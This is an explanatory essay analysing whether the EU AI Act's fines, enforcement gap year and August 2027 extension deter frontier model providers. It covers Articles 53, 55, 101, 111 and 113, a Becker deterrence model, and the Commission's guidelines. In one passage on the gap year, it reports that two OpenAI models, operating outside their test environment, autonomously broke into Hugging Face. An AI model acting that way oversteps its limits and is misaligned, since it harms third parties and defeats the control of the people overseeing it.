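# Do the EU AI Act's fines and grace periods deter frontier AI developers?

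## The duties, the regulator and what deterrence means

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a firm that breaches this chapter up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Frontier providers, the firms with models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, would probably do some of what the chapter requires even without the threat of a fine. The fine matters as a deterrent for the other requirements, where compliance costs money or delays a release.

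### Models, systems and systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by the risk of its uses. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. Article 3(63) of the Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many products. Because that wording is open to argument, the Commission added a numerical indicator in its guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Models with about a billion parameters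 typically need that much computation. A narrow model may fall outside the definition even if it exceeds this threshold, and a versatile model may qualify without reaching it.

In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission explains that a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become what the Act calls an AI system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on its GPT model. The 3 percent cap applies to penalties under the rules on models, and systems have separate penalties.

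The duties fall on the provider, meaning the firm that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The firm can be headquartered anywhere. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU, whether through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. The Commission reads this to include a model that a firm uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it sells to others. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

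Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have extra duties. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, a hundred times the indicator for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

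A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it does so. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a failed challenge gains the provider no extra time.

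### What a provider must do

Article 53 sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- Keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office on request.
- Give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations.
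- Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to detect and respect the notices by which rights holders keep their works out of data mining.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and usage information under a free licence. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open-weight developer at the frontier has the same duties as a closed one.

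Article 55 adds four more for models with systemic risk:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes documented adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the EU, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
- Track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
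- Keep the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on adequately secure against theft and attack.

Much of this wording, such as "adequate" security and "state of the art" testing, has no fixed meaning, and two honest engineers could disagree about whether a provider had met either standard. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider breached the rules intentionally or negligently. The article also covers obstruction by withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, or disobeying a request for corrective measures.

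### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, but the Commission has exclusive competence over these models, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. That regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. A provider therefore can't look for a lenient national enforcer, but there is also no national authority to make up for a slow or understaffed AI Office.

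The Office can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In a notice on these powers, the European Commission called technical compliance dialogues, in effect regular expert meetings with providers, its "first tool of choice". It said it may use the formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

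The duties are general, so the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting each one. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means" and argue why those means suffice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent firm to refuse. It notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust and non-signatories more requests for information.

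However, signing gives no immunity. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and they create no presumption that a provider complies with the law. Only a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could create that presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research note.

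### The three dates

Articles 111 and 113 set different start dates for the duties and the penalties. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Date | What changes | Models concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin | Models placed on the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including by fines | The same models |
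| 2 August 2027 | The duties begin for older models | Models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

The provider of a model released in September 2025 thus had duties from the day of release, but the Commission could not fine it for another eleven months. The provider of a model released in July 2025 has two years to comply.

### Becker's model of deterrence

In economics, deterrence means that someone refrains from breaking a rule because the expected punishment outweighs the gain. The standard model goes back to *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, cited here in its reprinted version (Becker, 1974). It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover all violations,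 from murder to tax evasion and traffic offences, and it applies easily to companies.

He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where $Y$ is the income from the offence, $p$ the probability of conviction, $f$ the punishment expressed in money, and $U$ the value the offender attaches to each outcome. With probability $p$ the offender keeps the income minus the fine, and otherwise keeps all of it. For a firm that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, $U$ drops out and the expression shrinks to $Y - pf$. The offence pays when $Y$ is larger than $pf$. The product $pf$ is the expected sanction.

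Becker discounted future losses only for prison terms, where the offender forgoes years of earnings. Fines on large companies can arrive years after the conduct, so the condition for a model provider needs a discount as well. The provider complies when

$$\frac{p\,F}{(1+r)^{T}} > G$$

with these variables:

- $G$ is the gain from the breach: the compliance costs saved, plus any profit from releasing a model earlier or with fewer restrictions.
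- $p$ is the probability that the Commission discovers the breach, proves it and imposes a fine that survives in court.
- $F$ is the fine actually imposed, which may be far below the cap.
- $T$ is the number of years between the gain and the payment.
- $r$ is the yearly return the firm can earn on the money in the meantime.

At a return of 10 percent, a fine that comes five years late has lost more than a third of its weight.

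Both $G$ and $p$ vary by duty. Writing documentation takes staff time, and anyone can check whether a provider has published a summary of its training data. Mitigating a systemic risk might mean holding back a capability while competitors release theirs, and an outsider can hardly tell whether the mitigation was good enough. If that is right, the condition is easiest to meet for the paperwork and hardest for the safety duties, which are the main reason models with systemic risk have a separate category.

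The gain is also smaller than the full cost of safety work, because a provider has commercial reasons to do some of it. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on a provider's model bear costs when it is unsafe. They will therefore pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to earn those fees. Only spending beyond that level belongs in $G$. Auditing and fines raise the investment further in the paper's model, but that result assumes perfect enforcement, which is in doubt here.

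Becker's treatment of the trade-off between $p$ and $f$ bears directly on a law with a cap. If offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the probability and doubling the fine leaves the expected sanction unchanged, and the state saves on investigators and courts. On that logic the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them enormously. The AI Act rules this out. It requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and it caps them. Once $F$ has reached the cap, only a higher $p$ or a shorter $T$ can add to the expected sanction. For any given gain there is a lowest probability of punishment at which compliance still pays,

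$$p^{*} = \frac{G\,(1+r)^{T}}{F_{max}}$$

and if the true probability is lower, no lawful fine will deter a firm that thinks only about money.

Becker also recorded a common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his framework, this holds only if offenders like risk. If they dislike it, raising the fine by a given percentage deters them more than raising the chance of being caught by the same percentage. The attitude of AI companies' boards to risk is unknown, though firms that stake tens of billions on uncertain training runs do not seem especially averse to it.

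### What the basic model omits

Reputation is the easiest omission to fix. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a reputational loss to the fine, so a firm complies when compliance costs less than the probability of a sanction times the combined fine and reputational loss. It illustrates this under Indian data protection law with assumed compliance costs of 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), a fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. Compliance then pays once the probability of a sanction exceeds about 3 percent, compared with 4 percent without the reputational loss. The difference is small because the fine is already large. Reputation would matter more where the fine is small relative to the gain from not complying. A frontier provider that sells to banks, hospitals and governments may have more to lose from a public finding of negligence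 than from the fine itself.

Orders to change or withdraw a product are harder to account for, because they are not sums of money and their cost is not capped at a percentage of turnover. A provider that has to take its main model off the EU market loses the model's revenue there for as long as the order lasts, and perhaps some customers permanently. A firm might therefore comply to avoid the order even if the fine alone would not deter it.

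The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Article 101 fines the provider, so an executive who decided to release an AI model before its evaluation was finished pays nothing. By the time the provider is fined, that executive may have collected a bonus for the launch and moved to a competitor. But managers' incentives can also encourage compliance. A head of legal affairs whose job is to keep the company out of proceedings may see even a trivial fine as a personal failure.

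Comparing only the gain from a violation with the fine leaves out willingness to obey the law as such. Becker included it in a catch-all variable $u$, which covers a person's readiness to commit an illegal act, and he noted that education might make people more law-abiding. This willingness could matter a good deal in practice. By the Commission's account, most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice and were implementing it before August 2026, while the Commission still could not fine anyone. Some may have done so because it was the law, and others because they knew the Commission would soon be able to fine them.

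## The first year: duties in force, fines not yet available

From August 2025 to August 2026, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 were binding, but the Commission had no power to punish breaches of them. This gap comes from Article 113, which sets a default starting date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions. The website EU Artificial Intelligence Act reproduces the current wording under *Article 113*. Point (b) gives several parts of the Act an earlier starting date of 2 August 2025, including Chapter V, which contains the duties of model providers, and Chapter XII, which contains the penalties for the whole Act. But it includes Chapter XII "with the exception of Article 101", the article on fines for model providers. Article 101 therefore kept the default date, and the European Union did not change it when it passed the Digital Omnibus. Some online versions of the Act give Article 101 a starting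 date of August 2025, presumably because the rest of its chapter began then.

The Commission's investigative powers also started a year after the duties. They are in Chapter IX, and Article 113(b) brings forward only Article 78, on confidentiality, from that chapter. The Commission therefore couldn't spend the year demanding documents and building cases. As Christoph notes, the AI Office could only engage with providers informally. The Commission did have one formal power, which was to decide under Article 52 whether a model posed systemic risk, so it could give a provider the extra safety duties a year before it could enforce them.

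Recital 179 of the original Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), justifies the early start of model providers' duties by the rapid pace of the technology, but gives no reason for delaying the fines in Article 101. A plausible reason is that neither providers nor the AI Office were ready. The Act required a Code of Practice by 2 May 2025, but the Code appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. The AI Office used the year to set up the "structures and competencies" it needed for enforcement, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

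The same recital does give a reason for having rules before anyone can enforce them. The Act's bans on certain AI practices also took effect before they could be enforced, and lawmakers expected them to affect other procedures in the meantime, such as civil lawsuits. The duties on model providers might have a similar effect, for example if a business customer sues over missing documentation, but the recital gives this reason only for the bans.

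### What the Commission said it would do

Shortly before the duties began, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that described its approach to enforcement as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". The AI Office wanted informal contact with providers while they were training their models, and it expected providers of models with systemic risk to report to it without being asked. The Commission suggested that providers that had not signed the Code compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps.

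The European Commission offered signatories more lenient treatment in a question-and-answer page on the Code. During the first year, if they did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". From 2 August 2026, the Commission would use fines to enforce full compliance.

The European Commission used weaker wording on another page, where it wrote that the Office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments" and did not mention violations of the Act. It justified this patience on the grounds that the Code had only just come out and some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place.

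The difference could matter in court. EU law protects firms that relied on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authority. A signatory that was a few months late with its security measures could cite the Commission's promise not to reproach it. The Commission could reply that it promised patience only with signatories that were slow to start, and that its other page was worded more cautiously. A provider that ignored the Code for a year after signing it would have a poor claim to good faith. Meta, which didn't sign, couldn't rely on the promise.

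The duties still applied during the first year. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the guidelines, states that providers of models released after 2 August 2025 "must comply". The law firm Wilson Sonsini also treats the duties as in force throughout the year, although the AI Office "lacked the powers to enforce" them.

### A breach that ended before August 2026

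These statements leave open whether the Commission can now fine a provider for what it did in the gap year. "Full compliance with fines from August 2026" could mean that the Commission will fine only breaches that happen from that date, or that from that date it can fine any breach since the duties began. The answer depends on when the breach took place.

Suppose a provider released a model in September 2025 without properly evaluating it, and withdrew it in June 2026 when a successor was ready. The main obstacle to a fine would be Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bars the Commission from punishing anyone for an act that was not an offence at the time, or from imposing a heavier penalty than the one "applicable at the time the criminal offence was committed".

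Article 49 would probably apply to fines under Article 101, even if the Commission objected that the fines are administrative and Article 49 concerns criminal offences. European courts consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the label. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has also applied the ban on retroactive penalties to the Commission's fines in competition cases. Those fines are similar to the ones in Article 101 because the Commission imposes both on companies, as a share of turnover, to deter violations.

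A better argument for the Commission is that the provider was already breaking the law and had fair warning of the possible fine. Article 101 covers a provider that infringed the relevant provisions of the Act and doesn't specify when the infringement must have occurred. The Official Journal published the 3 percent cap in July 2024, more than a year before the model's release. Fair warning carries some weight in this area of law. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to use a new, harsher method of calculating fines for conduct that had ended before the method was published. The Court held that the firms could reasonably have foreseen such a change.

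However, the Commission could already fine the pipe makers up to 10 percent of their turnover while the cartel was running, and the new method only changed how it used that power. In September 2025, the model provider faced no fine from the Commission because Article 101, which creates the fine, did not yet apply. The test under Article 49 of the Charter is which penalty was applicable, not whether a later penalty was foreseeable. The Commission could also argue that Article 101 is a procedural rule, since such rules normally take effect at once, even for older facts. But Article 101 creates the fine itself, rather than just choosing an authority to collect an existing one.

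A court would therefore very likely annul a fine for a breach that had ended by 2 August 2026. The breach would still have been unlawful, and the Commission could cite it in a later case, for instance to show that a provider knew what the duty required.

### A breach that continued past the date

Now suppose the provider left the same model on the market. Most of the duties, from keeping documentation up to date to maintaining adequate security, last for as long as the provider offers the model. If the provider was still neglecting one of them on 2 August 2026, it was in breach on a day when Article 101 applied, and the Commission can fine it for that. Such a fine is not retroactive, and EU courts routinely apply new rules to the future effects of a situation that began under old ones. Wilson Sonsini accordingly advises providers to work out which of their models are "currently subject" to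 the requirements and to enforcement. The only transitional period it mentions for general-purpose models is the one for models released before August 2025.

It is less clear whether the Commission can count the earlier months when it sets the amount. Article 101 requires it to consider how long an infringement lasted, and a breach that began in September 2025 had lasted more than ten months when the power to fine began. The nearest precedent comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a parallel ban on retroactive penalties. In *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), a man had abused his wife from 2000 to 2006, and Czech courts convicted him of a single continuing offence under a provision that dated only from 2004. The Court accepted this because his earlier acts had already been crimes under the older law and because treating everything as one offence had not made his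 sentence heavier. A model provider could argue that neither condition holds in its case, since its earlier omissions carried no penalty.

The Omnibus doesn't settle the point either. Its new Article 75c recognises continuing infringements for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and starts the limitation period only when the infringement ends. But the article doesn't cover fines on model providers, and a rule about how long an authority may wait to act doesn't show which months it may punish. The cautious course for the Commission would be to count the infringement from 2 August 2026 and use the earlier months only as evidence of intent or negligence.

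Duties with a deadline are harder to classify. A provider that crossed the systemic-risk threshold in October 2025 and notified the Commission in January 2026 was late, but its breach ended when it notified. A provider that has never notified is arguably still in breach. Oddly, this means a firm could escape fines for a missed deadline by complying at any time before August 2026, though the grace period may be meant to allow that.

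### A false or missing answer given later

A provider's position is weakest if it later gives false information about what it did in the first year. Article 101 punishes false or missing information separately, and the offence dates from the reply. If the Commission asks in November 2026 how a provider evaluated its model in September 2025, and the provider intentionally or negligently gives a misleading reply, the offence occurs in November 2026 and the full cap applies. Wilson Sonsini advises clients to check the accuracy of their replies because inaccurate ones can themselves lead to fines.

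The provider might argue that the Commission has no right to ask about a breach it can no longer punish. This argument is unconvincing if the model is still on the market, because the original evaluation bears on whether the provider is managing the model's risks today. The argument is stronger if the model has long been off the market. The provider might also refuse to incriminate itself, but in competition cases that right is narrow. Companies have to hand over documents and answer factual questions, and can refuse only to admit the infringement.

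A provider would not face a fine for a misleading statement made in an informal dialogue before August 2026, because no fine applied yet. If it repeats the statement in reply to a formal request, it commits a new offence. The gap year therefore gives limited protection to a firm with something to conceal from that period, which must either disclose it when the Commission asks or risk a fine that it would not have faced for the original breach.

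### What providers did in the gap year

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and published a system card describing the model's tests and safeguards the same day. That November, Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on tests for severe risks. These documents are weak evidence that the Act had any effect, though they look like compliance with the safety duties, because OpenAI had already published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, when the Act was still a draft.

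The training summary is a better test because it is a new requirement and must be public. Under the Commission's template, providers list, among other things, the internet domains from which they scraped the most content. GPT-5's system card describes the sources of its training data only in general terms, as public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. A provider that published only this would not have met the duty, and any member of the public could have noticed.

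Outsiders can see much less of how providers meet the safety duties. Providers send their notifications, incident reports and safety reports to the AI Office through a confidential platform. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office about its provider, but that right is also in Chapter IX, so it began only in August 2026. A lack of formal allegations from the gap year is therefore weak evidence of how many breaches there were.

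In July 2026, in the last weeks of this first year, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, operating outside their test environment, had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Commission's enforcement powers began only days after the incident.

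Benifei criticised how the EU found out but did not allege a breach. OpenAI broke the reporting duty only if the break-in was a "serious incident" involving a model that the duty covers, and OpenAI reported it late or not at all. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", including cyberattacks, as serious incidents. It was probably thinking mainly of attacks on a provider, and the wording is a weaker fit for a model attacking someone else. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to make a first report of such a breach. Reports are confidential, so a member of Parliament could learn of the break-in from a blog post even if the AI Office had received a report on time.

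Whether the Commission can fine a provider for reporting an incident late would also depend on when the provider reports it. If a report was due in mid-July and the provider filed it on 30 July, the breach ended before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. If the provider still had not reported the incident on 2 August, the breach continued into the period when the Commission can fine.

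### How much deterrence the gap removed

For standing duties, the gap mostly delayed the incentive to comply. In an invented example, a provider saves €1 million a month by neglecting such a duty on a model released in mid-September 2025. If it starts complying on 1 August 2026, it keeps about €10.5 million and risks no fine. Waiting another six months would save it a further €6 million but expose it to a fine. With a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, its maximum fine is €300 million, so even a 2 percent chance of the full fine would cancel the extra gain, ignoring any discount for the fine being paid later. A firm that thought only about money would neglect the duty for as long as it risked no fine and then comply. In practice it might start sooner, because documenting a training run as it happens is easier than reconstructing it a year later.

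The gap weakened the duties that matter most at release more than it weakened others. Testing a model thoroughly before launch can take weeks, and in a close race that delay may lose a provider far more money than the tests cost. A provider that skipped the tests in autumn 2025 could run them the following spring, after it had gained the commercial benefit of launching early, and have nothing left to be fined for by August. Models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, so a provider could gain much of the commercial value of an early launch within the gap year.

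## The extension to August 2027 for models already on the market

The extension comes from a single sentence in Article 111(3), which requires providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027.

The Digital Omnibus did not change that sentence. Article 1(39) of the amending regulation replaces Article 111(2), on high-risk systems, and adds Article 111(4), but does not change Article 111(3). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the website Eduverse reproduces, still has the same two dates.

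On its help desk for companies, the European Commission says the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models. It therefore doesn't seem to read "take the necessary steps" as requiring providers to make progress before that date, though the phrase could mean that. So the Commission is very unlikely to fine a provider in early 2027 for having done nothing so far.

The extension applies to individual models, not to firms. OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply for GPT-4o, released in 2024, but had to comply from the first day for any model it trained from scratch and released in 2026. The extension also doesn't cover products built on an older model. Under the new paragraph 4, if a system that generates text, images, audio or video was on the market before August 2026, its provider had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial, however old the underlying model is.

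### What providers must have done by August 2027

From August 2027, a provider that still offers an older model must meet all the duties in Article 53, and those in Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk. A provider based outside the EU also needs an authorised representative in the EU. Firms that have released newer models will already have done much of this work. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can write one copyright policy for all its models and may be able to reuse some risk mitigations. It must still prepare technical documentation and a training summary for each model.

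The summary is probably the hardest of these to produce years later. It must cover every stage of training and list the top 10 percent of the internet domains the provider scraped, ranked by amount of content, according to *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. A provider that collected its data in 2022 or 2023 had no legal reason to keep such records.

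The Commission's guidelines therefore relax the rules for older models. Providers don't have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data where this isn't possible for actions already taken, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case in the copyright policy and the summary. The drafting is muddled, because missing records may justify gaps in a summary but have little to do with retraining. Clifford Chance sensibly reads the guidelines as giving providers some leeway to omit information that they lack or that would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve.

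So if a provider's crawler ignored rights holders' opt-outs in 2023, the provider can probably keep selling the resulting model under the AI Act without retraining it. Rights holders can still sue under copyright law, which the guidelines do not affect. The guidelines offer no comparable relief from the safety duties. That seems reasonable, because a provider can test a finished model for dangerous capabilities and secure it against theft without knowing exactly what it was trained on.

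A provider can also avoid these duties by withdrawing the model before the deadline. Read literally, Article 111(3) covers every model that was on the market before August 2025, including withdrawn ones. But the Commission ties the duties to a model's lifecycle, which it defines as development, market availability and use. It would be odd to require up-to-date documentation for a model that nobody can use any more.

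### When an updated model counts as a new one

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the longest and usually most expensive stage, the model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. The developer then trains this base model further, for example to follow instructions or reason through problems, and may repeat this several times to produce new versions. The Act doesn't specify when such a version counts as a new model, so it's unclear from the Act alone whether a 2026 version of a 2024 model gets the extension.

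In its guidelines, the Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission adds that the extension covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A provider can therefore keep updating an older model until August 2027 without losing the extension.

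Clifford Chance is more cautious, finding that the guidelines "lend weight to an argument" for this reading but leave some issues open. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, is more cautious still and advises providers to consider whether their own work on a model is a significant change that creates a new one. The history of the guidelines favours Clifford Chance's reading. In earlier working documents, the Commission proposed that a provider's own modification would produce a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original training computation. The final version applies that threshold only to outside firms, which suggests that the Commission deliberately dropped it for the original provider.

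However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could disagree with them. Recital 97 of the Act says that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", without distinguishing between the original provider and anyone else. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, a product may also count as new after an overhaul that changes its original performance, purpose or type. Under either text, a provider that doubled a model's capabilities through further training would struggle to argue that the result was still the old model.

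The provider has an argument from the neighbouring paragraph on high-risk AI systems, but it is weaker than it looks. Under that paragraph, systems already on the market come under the Act only if their designs change significantly. Lawmakers included no such condition for models, so they arguably didn't want changes to end the extension. But they needed some event to end the exemption for high-risk systems, because most would otherwise be exempt forever, whereas the extension for models ends in 2027 anyway. The lack of a rule on changes also doesn't settle whether a heavily changed model is still the same model.

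In practice, a provider can rely on the guidelines for now, because only the Commission can fine it, and the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* that the Commission can't depart from its own published rules in an individual case without good reasons. The risk is that a business customer or rights holder could sue the provider in a national court over a missing document, and that court could ask the Court of Justice whether the model was on the market early enough to qualify for the extension.

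### A new pre-training run after August 2025

If a provider pre-trains a model from scratch in late 2025 and releases it in 2026, the model is new and the extension doesn't apply. The lawyers agree on this. A provider can't gain two years by selling a newly pre-trained model as version 4.1 of an old one.

The extension under Article 111(3) depends on when a model reached the EU market, not when it was trained. If a provider finished pre-training in May 2025 but released nothing based on that run until September, the model gets no extension, even though most of the work on it was done before the duties began to apply.

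A large run is a borderline case if it starts from the weights of an existing model (the numbers that encode what it has learned) instead of from random values. If the run is as large as the original one and extends the model's general capabilities, the Commission could reasonably call it foundational, while the provider would call it further development. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, also raises borderline cases. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, and gives that difficulty as a reason for its broad definition of a model. A provider could therefore argue that a small model distilled in 2026 belongs to the lifecycle of the 2024 model it imitates. That argument should fail if the small model had its own large pre-training run, as many do.

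### A 2026 release built on an older base model

Suppose the provider takes a base model that has been on the EU market since 2024, trains it further and releases the result in 2026 under a new name. Under the guidelines, the extension plausibly applies no matter how much the new training improved the model. The guidelines are most generous in this case, and a court would be most likely to disagree with them here.

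Developers commonly build new models on earlier pre-training runs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began, and presented it as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, released that May. If both rest on the same pre-training run, Anthropic has until August 2027 to comply for both. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been more open about its methods. It made V3.1, also released in August 2025, by training its December 2024 base model on about 840 billion more tokens (fragments of text), less than 6 percent of the 14.8 trillion in the original run. It then trained later versions from V3.1.

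Further training can also be much larger. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, as for pre-training. If a provider did the same in 2026 with an older base model that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to pre-train, it would add another $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, three times the amount that would make an outside firm the provider of a modified model. The Commission's guidelines would still treat the result as the same model because the original provider did the training.

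The rule has an especially odd effect near the threshold for systemic risk, which is $10^{25}$ operations. Suppose a base model was trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations and its provider adds $4 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026. The total of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ is above the threshold, since the Commission counts later training too. In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to monitor this total throughout the model's lifecycle and to notify it when the total crosses the threshold. But Article 111(3) postpones the Act's obligations with no exception for notification, so the provider could argue that it need not notify the Commission until August 2027. The Commission would have good reason to resist that argument, because the extra duties exist for models this capable.

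Outsiders usually can't tell which base model a release uses. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had not broadly released a frontier model from a new full-scale pre-training run since GPT-4o in May 2024. If that is right, OpenAI could argue that even GPT-5 qualifies for the extension. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-5's training for outsiders to check.

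### An outside firm's fine-tune of an older open-weight model

The one-third threshold does apply to outside firms, and the Commission uses it as an indicator of a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Meta reported using about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, so an outside firm would have to use more than about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ to modify it before crossing the threshold. Very few companies could afford that, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

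If the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model with systemic risk. A firm that modifies a very large model of unknown size may therefore become a provider after using much less compute than if the developer had published the figure.

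If its modification falls below the threshold, the outside firm isn't a provider of a general-purpose model, so it needs no extension, and the original provider keeps its own. Above the threshold, Clifford Chance concludes that the duties apply to the outside firm for any significant modification made from 2 August 2025, although it notes that the Commission avoided expressly calling the result a new model. On that reading, the extension would not cover the modified model, even though it still covers the original.

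Shortly before the guidelines came out, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued against this result in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025). It said the extension should cover every modified version of an older model, whoever made the changes. It argued that a downstream company can hardly explain its changes to a model's architecture if the original provider doesn't have to document that architecture until 2027. It also called it "farcical" that someone could sue a company over a minor tweak while the original model was protected.

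The example of the minor tweak fails because such a change would fall below the threshold. The Commission also limits the outside firm's documentation, copyright policy and training summary to the modification, so the firm can describe its own data and methods without the original provider's paperwork. The objection is stronger for models with systemic risk, because the outside firm must assess the risks of the whole modified model, possibly without seeing the original provider's evaluations. But a firm able to use more than $10^{25}$ operations on a modification can presumably afford to run its own tests.

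It is less clear whether the extension covers models that customers fine-tune through the provider's own service. OpenAI, for example, has let customers adapt GPT-4o with their own data while it kept the weights. The Commission thinks control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. If the provider made it, the adapted model remains part of the original model's lifecycle and keeps the extension.

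### Which older models are still on sale

The extension matters less if providers retire their older models quickly. The table covers the main models of five frontier providers in July 2025.

| Provider | Main models in July 2025 | Known plans for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 left ChatGPT in February 2026, but developers kept access at that point |
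| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet left Anthropic's developer platform in February 2026; Anthropic had guaranteed the other two only until May 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's cloud platform initially scheduled retirement for June 2026 at the earliest |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Not established |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta cannot recall weights that users have downloaded |

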